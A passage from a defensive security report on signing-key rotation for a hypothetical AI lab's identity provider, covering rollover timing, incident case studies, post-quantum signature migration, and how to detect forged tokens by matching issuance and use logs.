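An identity provider can start signing with a new key immediately, but each relying party caches the published key set and refreshes it on its own schedule. If the provider switches before relying parties have fetched the new public key, valid logins fail. If it leaves the old public key in the set too long, anyone who has stolen the old private key can keep forging tokens.

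### The stages of a rollover

When the invented lab replaces lab-key-7 with lab-key-8, it goes through seven stages:

1. Create lab-key-8 in the HSM.
2. Publish its public key in the key set, beside that of lab-key-7.
3. Wait while relying parties download the new list.
4. Start signing tokens with lab-key-8.
5. Stop signing with lab-key-7, normally at the same moment.
6. Withdraw the public key of lab-key-7 once the last tokens it signed have expired.
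7. Destroy every copy of the old private key. The draft guidance from Galluzzo and Regenscheid extends this to backups and archives, and recommends logging the destruction.

The waiting times depend on three quantities. Let $C$ be the longest that any relying party keeps its copy of the key set, and $T$ the longest lifetime of a token. Let $s$ be the clock error, meaning how far a relying party's clock may lag behind the lab's plus any grace period the relying party allows.

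Suppose the lab publishes lab-key-8 at time $P$. A relying party that downloaded the list a moment earlier may not look again until $P + C$. If it receives a token signed with lab-key-8 before then, it finds an unfamiliar key identifier and may reject a valid login. The first use of the new key, $F$, should therefore satisfy

$$F \ge P + C.$$

The lab signs its last token with lab-key-7 at time $L$. That token expires at $L + T$ by the lab's clock, but a relying party whose clock lags will accept it until $L + T + s$. Some relying party may also download the list just after the lab withdraws the old key, so the lab cannot count on old copies to keep that token working. The withdrawal, $W$, should satisfy

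$$W \ge L + T + s.$$

Software vendors and large websites follow the same rules. HCL Software's Domino server by default keeps a new key pending for as long as it tells applications to cache the key list, according to the company's instructions, *Key Rotation*. Administrators can lengthen that wait but not shorten it. The fashion retailer Zalando keeps an old key published for the longest token lifetime plus a safety buffer, according to the summary in sysdesign-wiki's *JSON Web Keys (JWK)* (2025).

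### When a stolen key stops working

Tokens forged with lab-key-7 fail only when relying parties drop its public key, and the slowest of them does so at

$$W + C.$$

The token lifetime $T$ does not limit the thief, who writes the expiry time and can sign a new token whenever one runs out.

Some products still accept a token signed with a retired key if the token's timestamps fall within the period when the key was in use. SecureAuth's *Manage signing keys* describes this behavior. Genuine tokens issued before the rotation keep working, but someone who has stolen the private key can backdate a forged token so that it is accepted too. SecureAuth also lets an administrator revoke a key while rotating it, which is the option to choose after a suspected theft.

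With 90-day rotation, one-hour tokens, a 24-hour cache and a clock error of five minutes, the lab's rollover might run as follows:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 November 2026, 12:00 | lab-key-7 signs its first token |
| 29 January 2027, 12:00 | The lab publishes lab-key-8 |
| 30 January, 12:00 | The lab switches signing to lab-key-8 |
| 30 January, 13:05 | The lab withdraws lab-key-7 |
| 31 January, 13:05 | The last relying party drops lab-key-7 |

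If someone steals lab-key-7 on its first day of use and nobody notices, the thief can forge tokens for 91 days and about an hour. A theft at a random moment in the signing period leaves the thief 46 days on average. With 30-day rotation the average would be 16 days, and with yearly rotation about 184. If the lab switches to lab-key-8 but forgets to withdraw lab-key-7, the thief can forge tokens indefinitely. Microsoft's 2016 key was still working in 2023 for this reason.

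Suppose the lab discovers the theft at noon on 10 December and withdraws the key at 12:10, without waiting for genuine tokens to expire. The slowest relying party may still accept forgeries until 12:10 the next day, which gives the thief ample time to copy out the model weights.

The lab must also start signing with a new key at once, and a relying party with an old copy of the list will not have that key. Unless it checks for an update, it will accept the thief's tokens and reject the employees' tokens for up to a day.

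A standby key avoids the second problem. Auth0's *Tenant Signing Key Rotation* explains that Auth0 normally publishes two public keys for each customer, the current one and the next one. In an emergency, the provider can switch to the next key, which relying parties already hold.

That readiness gives a thief more time to use a stolen key, because relying parties accept the standby key's signatures from the day they download it. If each key spends 90 days on standby and 90 days signing, someone who steals it on the first day can use it for about 181 days. Galluzzo and Regenscheid count only active use toward a key's maximum period, so a rotation policy can look twice as strict as it is. The lab should keep the standby key in a separate HSM that the signing service cannot reach until the switch, so that an intruder on the signing server can't use both keys.

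### How long relying parties keep a key

The provider can suggest a cache time when it sends the list, but each application decides how long to keep its copy, and HCL warns that some ignore the suggestion. $C$ in the formulas is therefore the longest time any of the lab's applications keeps its copy. For example, web applications built with one 2012 Microsoft tool refresh their keys when the web server restarts them, which by default happens every 29 hours.

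Developers are commonly advised to cache keys for a long time. In *JWKS rotation frequency*, a thread on Okta's developer forum, libra04ts asked whether to fetch the keys every five minutes. A respondent called that quite frequent and suggested once a day or even less. This is reasonable for avoiding needless traffic, but it gives a thief an extra day or more to use a stolen key after its emergency withdrawal.

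Microsoft recommends that applications refresh the key list every hour and keep each key for 24 hours, and says this lets them respond quickly when it removes a key. But its sample procedure leaves removed keys in the cache until they expire. Each refresh resets the 24-hour life of the keys still on the list, so an application can trust a withdrawn key for up to 24 hours after last seeing it there, despite having downloaded the correct list many times since. Deleting the missing keys after each successful download would cut the delay to about an hour.

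Under the same guidance, applications should download the list immediately when a token names an unknown key, but at most once every five minutes. The immediate download keeps valid logins from failing during a rollover, and the limit stops anyone from flooding the provider with download requests by sending tokens with invented key identifiers. Downloading the list this way doesn't stop someone who has stolen a signing key, because their tokens name a key that the application already has.

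The lab could have its own applications refresh the key list every five minutes, replace the whole list after each successful download, and keep the last good copy for up to a day if downloads fail. Withdrawing a key would then normally take effect within five minutes, and a short failure of the key server would not lock anyone out. Even if all 200,000 of the lab's programs checked tokens themselves, together they would request one small file about 667 times a second, which an ordinary web cache can easily handle. An attacker who could block an application's downloads could still keep using a withdrawn key there for up to a day, so repeated download failures should raise an alarm.

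### Recommended rotation periods

Because the draft and final versions of Interagency Report 8587 group systems differently, the table gives both limits for each combination. The final figures are those that Mascellino reports:

| System | Draft, December 2025 | Final, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service, one key for many customers, high impact | 30 days | 90 days |
| Cloud service, one key for many customers, lower impact | 30 days | 1 year |
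| Cloud service, one key per customer, high impact | 3 months | 90 days |
| Cloud service, one key per customer, lower impact | 3 months | 1 year |
| An organization's own servers, high impact | 1 year | 90 days |
| An organization's own servers, lower impact | 1 year | 1 year |

The final version is stricter only for high-impact systems on an organization's own servers. It allows a cloud key shared by many lower-impact customers to sign for a year instead of a month.

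NIST had asked reviewers to comment on both the length of the periods and the way it grouped the systems. Mascellino gives no reason for the change. The most likely reason is practical, since a provider with thousands of customers can't replace a key every month if some customers must install each new certificate by hand. Rating by impact also makes sense, because it requires more work where a forged token would do more harm. But a thief gains more from a key that gives access to 10,000 customers' accounts than from one that gives access to a single customer's, and the final limits no longer reflect that difference.

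Commercial practice varies widely. Okta's *Key rotation* gives a schedule of four rotations a year, with new keys normally generated a few weeks ahead so that customers' caches can update. That is one rotation about every 91 days, just over the limit for high-impact systems. The schedule can change without notice, and Okta has no built-in alert before a rotation, so customers who want one must monitor the published key set themselves. Microsoft promises no fixed interval and says applications should be ready for a change at any time. Both companies can rotate keys immediately in an emergency.

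Organizations that run their own software often rotate keys less often. Apereo's *JWKS Rotation*, the documentation for the open-source login server CAS, reports that modest installations tend to change keys every six months. Citing NIST's general guidance on key management, SecureAuth suggests using a private key for one to three years, far longer than the new report allows for a high-impact system. Keycloak, a popular open-source identity provider, still listed automatic signing-key rotation as future work in January 2026, according to Łaskawiec's (2026) comparison of Keycloak with the draft, *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*.

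### Two rollovers that failed

On 8 January 2026 the identity company Logto began signing tokens with a new key before every application had the matching public key. According to Logto's *Postmortem* (2026), the company had mistakenly left caching on for one of its web domains, so some applications kept using an old copy of the key set and could not verify new tokens. For about an hour, some customers' users could not log in, and some customers may have been locked out of Logto's management console. Engineers cleared the cache, switched back to the previous key, and then cleared the cache again. The company's tests had not covered caching as it worked in production.

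Logto could return to the old key because nobody had stolen it. After a theft, returning to the old key would also restore the thief's access, so an emergency rotation has to work the first time.

Microsoft made the opposite mistake in March 2021, when it withdrew a key too soon. According to the company's preliminary account, relayed by Turscak (2021) in *Notification*, an automated system regularly removed old keys from Azure Active Directory's published list. Staff had marked one key "retain" for longer than usual to support a complicated migration between clouds, but a bug made the system ignore the mark and remove the key.

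The key disappeared from the list at about 19:00 UTC on 15 March. As applications downloaded the new list, they stopped accepting tokens signed with that key, and users lost access to Teams, Exchange, the Azure portal and many other services. Microsoft restored the list at 21:05, but each application recovered only when it refreshed its own copy. Some storage services kept the bad list until Microsoft pushed an update to clear it. The company declared the incident over at 09:25 the next morning.

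After a related outage in September 2020, Microsoft had begun adding safeguards for changes to its identity system. The first phase covered adding a key, but safeguards for removing one were not due until the middle of 2021. A backup authentication system could issue tokens, but applications still needed the damaged list to check them.

The Cyber Safety Review Board wrote that a major cloud outage in 2021 led Microsoft to stop rotating its consumer keys. This may have been the March outage. The year matches, both accounts give key rotation as the cause, and the services affected in March included Xbox Live, which people use with consumer accounts. But the Board linked the outage it described to the manual process for consumer keys, whereas the March failure came from automation in the enterprise system.

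If it was the same outage, the Board's preferred remedy, automatic rotation, needs a safeguard. Automation keeps keys from being forgotten, but it can also remove a working key from every application in the world within hours. A simple safeguard would be to block the withdrawal of any key that has signed a token within the past $T + s$, unless two people approve an emergency override. This check would probably have stopped the March bug from removing the key, because tokens signed with it were still in use.

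### Applications that cannot follow a rollover

SAML applications cause much of the difficulty in rotating keys. In many of them, an administrator uploads the identity provider's certificate once and the application trusts only that certificate, which is known as pinning. Pinning stops an attacker from adding a key to the list, but someone must replace the certificate at every rollover. If the application can hold only one certificate, the lab and the application's administrator have to switch at the same moment, because logins fail until both have switched.

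If six of the lab's 20 applications have pinned certificates, rotating keys yearly requires six manual changes a year, rotating every 90 days requires about 24, and rotating every 30 days requires about 73. An administrator who makes 73 changes a year will eventually get one wrong. Microsoft describes applications that need manual updates or support only a single key as inherently less secure and less reliable.

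Other applications download the key set only when they start. They work until the first rollover, which may come long after the developer has left. For some older applications, Microsoft suggests a test: replace the stored key with a wrong value and see whether the application fetches the right one and lets the user in. The lab could run the same test in its test environment before approving any new application.

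A ship, a mine or an isolated data center may be offline for weeks. If a site updates its key list once a month, its $C$ is 30 days. The lab then has to publish each new key a month before using it, and a stolen key could still work at the site for a month after the lab withdraws it. Even the operators of the internet's domain name system postponed a change of their root key in 2017 after finding that some servers had not picked up the new one.

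The lab should not slow every rollover to suit its slowest site. It can give isolated sites their own signing key, which the other applications reject, and restrict what a login there can reach. For an old SAML application, the validating proxy described earlier can fetch new keys automatically. If neither is possible, the lab should record the application as an exception with a named owner and keep it away from model weights.

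### An attacker who takes the next key

Rotation works best against a one-time leak. A key left in an old backup, a crash dump or a former employee's laptop becomes useless when relying parties drop it, even if nobody discovers the leak. Rotation also limits an intruder who misused an HSM to sign tokens for future dates. With 90-day rotation, tokens signed in advance for the coming year stop working after 91 days at most.

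Rotation does much less against an intruder who still has access, because they can copy or misuse lab-key-8 in the same way as lab-key-7. It also doesn't help against a thief who acts quickly, because stealing the weights might take an afternoon and no practical rotation schedule is that short.

Supporters of frequent rotation can answer that each new key forces the intruder to come back, which is another chance to be caught. Suppose the lab has a 10% chance of noticing each theft, independently of the others. To keep access for a year, the intruder needs about four keys with 90-day rotation and about twelve with 30-day rotation. The chance of detection is then

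$$1 - 0.9^{4} \approx 0.34 \quad\text{or}\quad 1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 0.72.$$

With yearly rotation it is 10%. These figures overstate the benefit of rotation because the thefts are not independent. An intruder who leaves a hidden program on the server can copy every new key, and a lab that missed the first theft will probably miss the later ones too.

Preventing the key from being copied is therefore more useful than rotating it more often. If the key is in a well-run HSM, rotating it every 30 days instead of every 90 would add little protection and triple the number of rotations, each of which could cause an outage. The shorter period is easier to justify for a key held in software, although moving that key into an HSM would be a better use of the same effort.

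The most convincing reason to rotate every 90 days is that it gives a lab practice for emergency key changes. Duende Software's *Why Signing Key Rotation Matters in OpenID Connect and Duende IdentityServer* (2026) lists readiness for such changes among the benefits, along with keeping up with new algorithms. By changing keys four times a year, a lab finds out which applications fail while it can still safely return to the old key. Avoiding rotation because it once caused an outage makes the next one riskier, since more applications will depend on the old key by then.

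### Rehearsing an emergency rotation

A routine rollover does not test everything an emergency needs. It leaves a day for caches to refresh and an hour for old tokens to expire, and it assumes that the signing system is trustworthy. The lab should rehearse the faster version at least once a year, in roughly this order:

1. Remove the intruder from the signing system, or move signing to a clean one. If the lab cannot tell whether the intruder has gone, it should use a key from separate equipment. In 2023 Microsoft replaced enterprise signing keys as well as consumer ones, and according to the Board it issued the new keys from the infrastructure it considered safer.
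2. Switch signing to the standby key and withdraw the stolen key at once. Genuine tokens signed with the stolen key will fail along with the forged ones, so programs should spread out their requests for replacements.
3. Clear the stolen key from caches. Restarting an application usually empties its memory, but a copy may remain on disk or in a web cache in front of the key server. Administrators of pinned applications have to delete the old certificate by hand, or block logins until they can.
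4. End the sessions and cancel the temporary credentials that relying parties granted on the strength of tokens signed with the stolen key, since these outlive the key.
5. Confirm that every application now refuses the stolen key.

Organizations often skip the last two steps. *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* (Wes, 2026) describes a CISA exercise in which two organizations lacked mature procedures for revoking stolen tokens. In one case, the testers exchanged a stolen refresh token for a new application credential, which survived the organization's response. Wes recommends measuring the time from the revocation command until the last important system refuses access. This is a much better measure than the time it takes to withdraw a key, because a key could be withdrawn in a minute while forged tokens keep working all day.

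The lab can take the measurement during an ordinary rollover, after it withdraws lab-key-7 but before it destroys the private key. Every few minutes, it can use that key to sign a token for a test user with no permissions and present the token to all 20 applications. Each token needs a new timestamp, since an application might otherwise refuse it only because it had expired. If 18 applications refuse the key within five minutes, one takes 24 hours and one never refuses it, the lab knows which two to repair. It should destroy the key only after every application has refused it.

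The lab should also rehearse at night or on a weekend, with some of the usual staff absent. If engineers log in to the key management system through the identity provider they are repairing, a failed rotation can lock them out, much as Logto's customers may have lost access to their console. The lab needs an emergency account that does not depend on the signing key. The account's hardware security key should be kept in a safe, and any use of the account should trigger an alarm.

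## Replacing the signature algorithm

An HSM, a careful signing service and regular rotation all rest on the assumption that nobody can compute a private key from its public key. If that assumption fails, an attacker can forge tokens without access to the lab's equipment. Identity providers publish their public keys, so the attacker already has the input for that computation. Hiding them would help very little, because two tokens signed with the same RSA key are enough to work out the modulus $n$, and one elliptic-curve signature narrows the public key down to a few candidates.

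The ROCA flaw made such a computation possible in 2017, but only for RSA keys from one faulty library. A July 2026 case involved the signature algorithm itself. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview started from two public keys for HAWK-256 and, in a few hours on one server, computed keys that could sign in place of the real ones. HAWK-256 is a small challenge version of HAWK, a scheme that NIST was considering as a standard and that no deployed system used.

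### What would break RSA-2048 and P-256

Most identity providers sign tokens with RSA-2048. Most of the others use the elliptic curve P-256, which appears in the header as "ES256".

Anyone who can factor $n$ into its two primes can compute the private number $d$ at once. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to do this. The powers of a number $a$, taken modulo $n$, repeat after some number of steps $u$. If $u$ is even, then

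$$(a^{u/2} - 1)(a^{u/2} + 1)$$

is a multiple of $n$, and each bracket often contains one of the primes. For $n = 15$ and $a = 2$, the powers run 2, 4, 8, 1 and then repeat, so $u$ is 4 and the brackets are 3 and 5. An ordinary computer cannot find $u$ for a 2048-bit $n$ in any reasonable time, but a large enough quantum computer could.

Shorter RSA keys are much weaker. In February 2020, researchers used ordinary computers to factor RSA-250, an 829-bit test number. NIST stopped allowing 1024-bit keys for new signatures after 2013, and the JWT standards require at least 2048 bits for RS256. The lab should still look for short keys in its oldest applications.

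With P-256, the private key is a number $d$, and the public key is the point on a curve that results from adding a fixed point to itself $d$ times. Recovering $d$ from the public key takes an ordinary computer about $2^{128}$ steps by the best published method. Shor's algorithm solves this problem too. Because P-256 uses much shorter numbers than RSA, breaking it would probably take a smaller quantum computer than breaking RSA-2048. Nobody has built one large enough to break either.

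A new mathematical attack might run on ordinary computers, so it could do harm much sooner. It might also affect only one of the two algorithms, since a faster way to factor numbers would not obviously help against elliptic curves. Or it might weaken an algorithm without fully breaking it. If an attack cut the work for P-256 from $2^{128}$ steps to $2^{80}$, most criminals still couldn't afford the computation, but a government might pay for it to recover a key that gives access to a frontier lab's model weights.

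Rotation helps only if deriving a private key from its public key takes longer than relying parties trust that public key. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google estimated that a quantum computer with under a million noisy qubits could factor a 2048-bit RSA modulus in less than a week. Under the lab's 90-day schedule, relying parties can see and trust each public key for about 92 days, which would leave the attacker about 85 days to forge tokens. A standby key published 90 days early would be worse, because the attacker could compute the private key before the lab signed anything with it, even if the lab's copy had never left its separate HSM.

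### The replacement, and the November attack on lattices

The main replacement is ML-DSA, a signature algorithm that NIST standardized in August 2024. Its private key consists of two lists of polynomials with small coefficients, $x$ and $\varepsilon$. The public key is a table of random polynomials, $A$, together with

$$t = Ax + \varepsilon,$$

where all the arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime. Without the small errors in $\varepsilon$, anyone could solve for $x$ with ordinary algebra. With them, no known method is practical, even on a quantum computer.

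To sign, the provider picks a random $y$, hashes the leading digits of $Ay$ together with the message to get $c$, and computes $z = y + cx$. The signature consists of $z$, $c$ and a few hints about rounding. The relying party computes

$$Az - ct = Ay - c\varepsilon.$$

Because $c\varepsilon$ is small, the leading digits still match those of $Ay$ once the hints correct for rounding, so hashing them with the message gives $c$ again. If $z$ would reveal something about $x$, the signer discards it and starts over with a new $y$.

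ML-DSA is based on structured lattices. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that against ML-DSA the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier ones, which were already far from feasible. However, larger keys would add much less security against quantum attacks than cryptographers had believed. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers.

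The panel expects the attack to improve but still recommends moving to ML-DSA, because far smaller quantum computers could break RSA and elliptic curves. NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

### Undisclosed discoveries about current cryptography

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use." It named no algorithm. NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). British officials have also confirmed an undisclosed discovery, according to a report quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The discoveries' existence is therefore well established,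 but the public does not know which algorithms they weaken, by how much, or what an attack would cost.

Cryptographers have tried to infer the answer from the NSA's advice. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA might be fine for now. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, was briefed on the matter and tells people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. However, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption.

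In its guidance, NSA tells operators to remove several widely used algorithms. But as Matishak and Martin point out, it does not call them broken, and none is approved for national security systems. The agency might have given much the same advice without any new discovery, so the guidance is fairly weak evidence against P-256 in particular. Prince's statement is stronger evidence because of the briefing, but it is much less specific.

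It is sensible for a lab that signs with P-256 to switch to 3,072-bit RSA now, since the change takes little work. NSA's guidance suggests that RSA of this length may serve as a stopgap, and RS256 already allows it. The main drawback is slower signing. RSA signing time grows roughly with the cube of the key length, so an HSM that makes 1,000 RSA-2048 signatures a second would make about 300 with the longer key. The hypothetical lab's morning peak of 278 signatures a second is close to that limit, so it would want a second HSM to share the load.

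### The deadlines

Executive Order 14412 of 22 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) requires federal agencies' high-value assets and high-impact systems to use post-quantum methods for key establishment, in which two computers agree on an encryption key, by 31 December 2030. They must do the same for digital signatures by 31 December 2031. Encryption comes first because an adversary can record traffic today and decrypt it later, whereas a forged token is useful only while relying parties still accept the signing key. Valsorda argues that the December warnings have made signatures urgent as well.

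The order calls for a proposed rule that would require covered contractors to comply with NIST's post-quantum standards by the end of 2030. The order does not bind private labs directly, but under such a rule, a lab that sells to the government could face an earlier deadline for signatures than the agencies it supplies.

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) gives NIST's own timetable. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that the older algorithms will be deprecated after 2030, which generally means that users may keep using them at their own risk, and disallowed after 2035. Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026) notes that the 2030 date covers RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size, so 3,072-bit RSA gets no extra time.

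These dates look optimistic. NIST estimates that the full change could take 10 to 20 years, and an October audit found that none of 24 large agencies had fully addressed the three preparatory practices it examined. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that national security systems have a much earlier date, 1 January.

### Support for ML-DSA

To sign tokens with ML-DSA, a lab needs support from the token format, its HSMs, its identity provider and every relying party. The token format is nearly ready. The IETF specification *ML-DSA for JOSE and COSE*, a late-stage draft at the end of 2025, gives each version of ML-DSA a name for the token header. It also requires each published key to be labeled with the one algorithm it is for, which protects against algorithm confusion.

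HSM manufacturers are further along. Thales and Entrust added ML-DSA to their main products in 2025, AWS added it to its key management service that June, and version 3.2 of PKCS#11 includes it. Government validation has been slower. CyberScoop reports that NIST had only recently tested its first post-quantum module and that staff losses had slowed work on the validation queue. The executive order gives NIST until 19 December 2026 to revise the process to make validation faster.

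Identity providers are the bottleneck in replacing the signature algorithm. At the end of 2025, Entra ID, Okta and Auth0 still signed customers' login tokens with RSA. Coker (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* that Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare aim to finish their post-quantum migrations by 2029. A customer can check progress in the provider's published configuration, which lists the supported signing algorithms.

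### Tokens too large for their headers

ML-DSA signatures are much longer than the ones they replace. Tokens carry signatures as Base64 text, which makes the signatures a third longer. The last column is based on an assumed 1,500 characters for the rest of the token, which is plausible for an employee who belongs to many groups.

| Algorithm | Signature, bytes | Encoded, characters | Whole token, characters |
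|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 | 64 | 86 | 1,586 |
| RSA-2048 | 256 | 342 | 1,842 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 3,227 | 4,727 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 | 4,412 | 5,912 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 6,170 | 7,670 |

Programs usually send a token in a request header, and web servers limit header size to prevent overload. By default, Apache accepts up to 8,190 bytes in one header field. Tomcat, a common server for Java applications, allows 8,192 bytes for all of a request's headers combined. A single token fits under either limit with any of these algorithms, although ML-DSA-87 leaves only about 500 bytes on Tomcat for cookies and everything else. A request with two tokens, one for the user and one for the program acting on the user's behalf, would exceed Tomcat's limit even with ML-DSA-44. Browsers also limit a cookie to about 4,096 bytes, so an application that stores the whole token in one cookie would fail with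 every version of ML-DSA in the table.

CIRG recommends the highest security level each application can support. For many applications that will mean ML-DSA-65 until someone raises the size limits on every server and proxy along the way. The lab can also shorten its tokens by leaving out group lists, or have each application check the token once and then set a small session cookie.

Errors will first affect users who belong to the most groups. These are often administrators, so a trial with a few ordinary accounts could easily miss the errors. The lab can test for them before its identity provider supports ML-DSA by adding a dummy claim of about 3,050 characters to an RSA token, which makes the token as long as one signed with ML-DSA-65.

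### Running two algorithms side by side

NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) describes agility as the ability to replace algorithms while preserving security and keeping systems running. The lab cannot update all 20 applications in one night, so it will need to support two algorithms for a time. Its identity provider can publish an RSA key and an ML-DSA key, and sign each token with whichever algorithm the receiving application can verify.

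Suppose 17 applications have moved to ML-DSA. The RSA public key has to stay in the published key set for the other three, so the 17 cannot wait for the lab to withdraw it. Each must remove RS256 from its own list of accepted algorithms. Otherwise, an attacker who has computed the RSA private key can sign an RS256 token that the application will accept, even though it can also verify ML-DSA. Rotating to a new RSA key would not help for long, because the attacker could compute that private key too.

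The lab can also put both kinds of signature on every token. This protects against a flaw in either algorithm, but only if relying parties insist that both signatures verify. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone breaks the elliptic curve in the next few years and a 2% chance that someone breaks ML-DSA, independently of each other. If relying parties accept either signature, the chance that an attacker can forge tokens is

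$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.98 \approx 0.07,$$

which is worse than using ML-DSA alone. If they require both, it is $0.05 \times 0.02$, or one in a thousand.

The compact form of a JWT has room for only one signature, and the revised IETF advice is for relying parties to reject the longer form. A separate IETF draft works within this limit by combining an ML-DSA signature and an elliptic-curve signature into a single value with its own algorithm name. Adding P-256 to ML-DSA-65 this way lengthens the token by only 86 characters. CIRG encourages such hybrids when the two schemes are based on different mathematics. NIST allows them but warns of added complexity, security risks and cost. For the key that protects model weights, a hybrid seems worthwhile once well-tested libraries support it, but the lab should not delay ML-DSA until then.

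The three applications still on RSA need a replacement date, and until then the lab should put the validating proxy in front of them. The lab should also extend its negative tests to send every application that has moved off RSA a correctly signed RS256 token, which the application must refuse.

Even then, the applications download the key set over a web connection, and the server usually proves its identity with an RSA or P-256 certificate. An attacker who could compute that certificate's private key and intercept the connection could supply a false key set containing their own ML-DSA key. The lab therefore has to replace those certificates as well.

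## Detecting tokens the identity provider never issued

A forged token passes every signature check, whether the attacker copied the signing key, misused an HSM or computed the private key from the public one. Galluzzo told Fierce Network that a compromised signing key makes attacks much harder to detect. Galluzzo and Regenscheid say that in many incidents, defenders could detect misused tokens only by analyzing account activity and logs.

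One useful test is to compare those logs. Every token that a relying party accepts should match an issuance record from the identity provider, and every issuance record should trace back to a login. If a token has no issuance record, either someone forged it or the lab lost the record.

### Matching each token to a login

When the engineer opens the cloud console, the hypothetical lab should end up with three records:

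| | Login record | Issuance record | Use record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by | Identity provider | Identity provider | Cloud console |
| Session | 82 | 82 | |
| Token identifier | | 5031 | 5031 |
| User | employee-4417 | employee-4417 | employee-4417 |
| Application | | cloud-console | cloud-console |
| Key identifier | | lab-key-7 | lab-key-7 |
| Time (UTC) | 08:59:58 | 09:00:00 | 09:00:02 |

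A monitoring program takes each use record and looks for an issuance record with the same token identifier. It then checks that the user, application and key identifier match in both records, and that the token was used after it was issued and before it expired, allowing for a few minutes of clock error. Finally, it traces the session number back to a login.

Matching only the token identifier is not enough. A forger who has seen one genuine token can copy its identifier, 5031, into a forged token for another employee, and only the user field will differ. If the forger also copies the user and the times and adds a single group, every field in the table will match. Both sides can catch this by logging a hash of the whole token, which changes if any claim does.

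One login can lead to twenty tokens, so the session links each token to the login. If the login started session 82, all twenty issuance records should carry that session number. For a training job or an AI agent, the cloud platform's signed statement replaces the login.

Many applications log the user and the time but not the token identifier, so the lab can only check whether the identity provider issued that user any token for that application in the past hour. An engineer's genuine login at 9:00 would hide a forged token used at 9:30, so a forger who works during office hours has a good chance of going undetected.

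### When different organizations hold the logs

If the lab runs its own identity provider and rents its cloud storage, it holds the records of logins and token issuance, and the cloud company holds the records of token use. If it also rents the identity provider, it may hold none of these records. In the draft guidance's example for hosted software, the provider is responsible for issuing and signing tokens and for infrastructure logs, and the customer is responsible for application logs.

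Galluzzo and Regenscheid require cloud providers to give federal customers information about their token logs, and recommend automating access to it. They also require identity providers to monitor token use, including location, device and implausibly fast travel, and recommend that those providers be able to link tokens to actions across an organization's services. A private lab has to negotiate for the same data. Before buying an application, it should ask whether the log includes the token identifier and how soon the records arrive.

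A relying party that doesn't want to give the identity provider a full record of its users' activity could send only token identifiers and hashes, which are enough for the provider to check whether it issued the tokens. The provider could send warnings back through the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a standard way for connected organizations to exchange security events. The usefulness of this depends on how accurate the warnings are and how quickly they arrive.

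### What each attack leaves in the logs

| Attack | Login record | Issuance record | HSM signature record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a genuine token | Genuine | Genuine | Genuine |
| Copying the signing key | None | None | None |
| Using the HSM as a signing oracle | None | Usually none | Present |
| Controlling the whole identity provider | Possibly false | Possibly false | Present |

Comparing records of token use with the identity provider's issuance records works best for detecting tokens signed with a copied key, because those tokens have no matching issuance record. A stolen token passes this test because the identity provider issued it, so the lab has to look for other signs, such as the token moving to a new device.

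An intruder who sends requests straight to the HSM leaves a signature record but no issuance record. If the intruder uses the normal issuing program, that program may write an ordinary issuance record, and then the only sign of forgery is the missing login.

An attacker who controls the identity provider can create both a false login record and a false issuance record. Sending the logs to a separate system protects old entries from changes but does not stop the attacker from adding new, false ones. The lab therefore needs evidence of logins from a source other than the identity provider. The signing service described earlier could record each security-key response it verifies. The lab's device management system could also show whether the engineer's laptop was on at the time of a recorded login.

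### Refusing unrecorded tokens at once

Comparing logs detects a forged token only after the relying party has accepted it. If the logs take 15 minutes to arrive and be compared, the attacker has at least 15 minutes of access. Copying out the model weights could take over two hours, so an alert at that point could still stop most of the theft. The alert would be much less useful against an attacker who wanted a few emails.

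With stateful tokens, the relying party can refuse at once any token that the identity provider has no record of issuing. Google redesigned its identity system to rely on such tokens as much as possible, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. Google gives each credential a unique identifier and records the identifier in a database when it issues the credential. Someone with a copied signing key can write any identifier into a token but cannot add it to the database. The database should also store the user and the application, so that a forger cannot reuse a genuine identifier in a token for another user or application.

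Google adopted stateful tokens, which are checked against a database of issued tokens, after attackers targeted its login system in Operation Aurora in 2009. It still uses some stateless tokens, but it shortened their validity period and automated key rotation where it could. The Board lists stateful tokens among the practices that would have helped prevent, limit or detect the 2023 intrusion. In that intrusion, Microsoft's mail system accepted tokens that Microsoft had never issued, and a database check would have rejected them.

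The check has to work whenever anyone logs in. If the database fails, an application can either refuse every login or rely on the signature alone. An attacker who can overload the database would benefit from the second option. The lab should refuse logins to the application that manages model weights, since this would affect only about twenty people a day. The cafeteria's ordering system can accept the signature alone.

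Third-party services that rely on a cloud provider's identity system verify token signatures themselves and have no access to the provider's database. The Board notes that stateful checking is not possible for these services, but this seems slightly too strong, because some protocols let an outside application ask the issuer directly. In what Galluzzo and Regenscheid call back-channel presentation, the browser carries only a temporary reference, which the application uses to fetch the token from the identity provider. A forger has no valid reference, because the provider never created a matching token. The draft notes that this creates an opportunity to detect forged tokens, and advises against sending tokens through the browser in high-risk cases.

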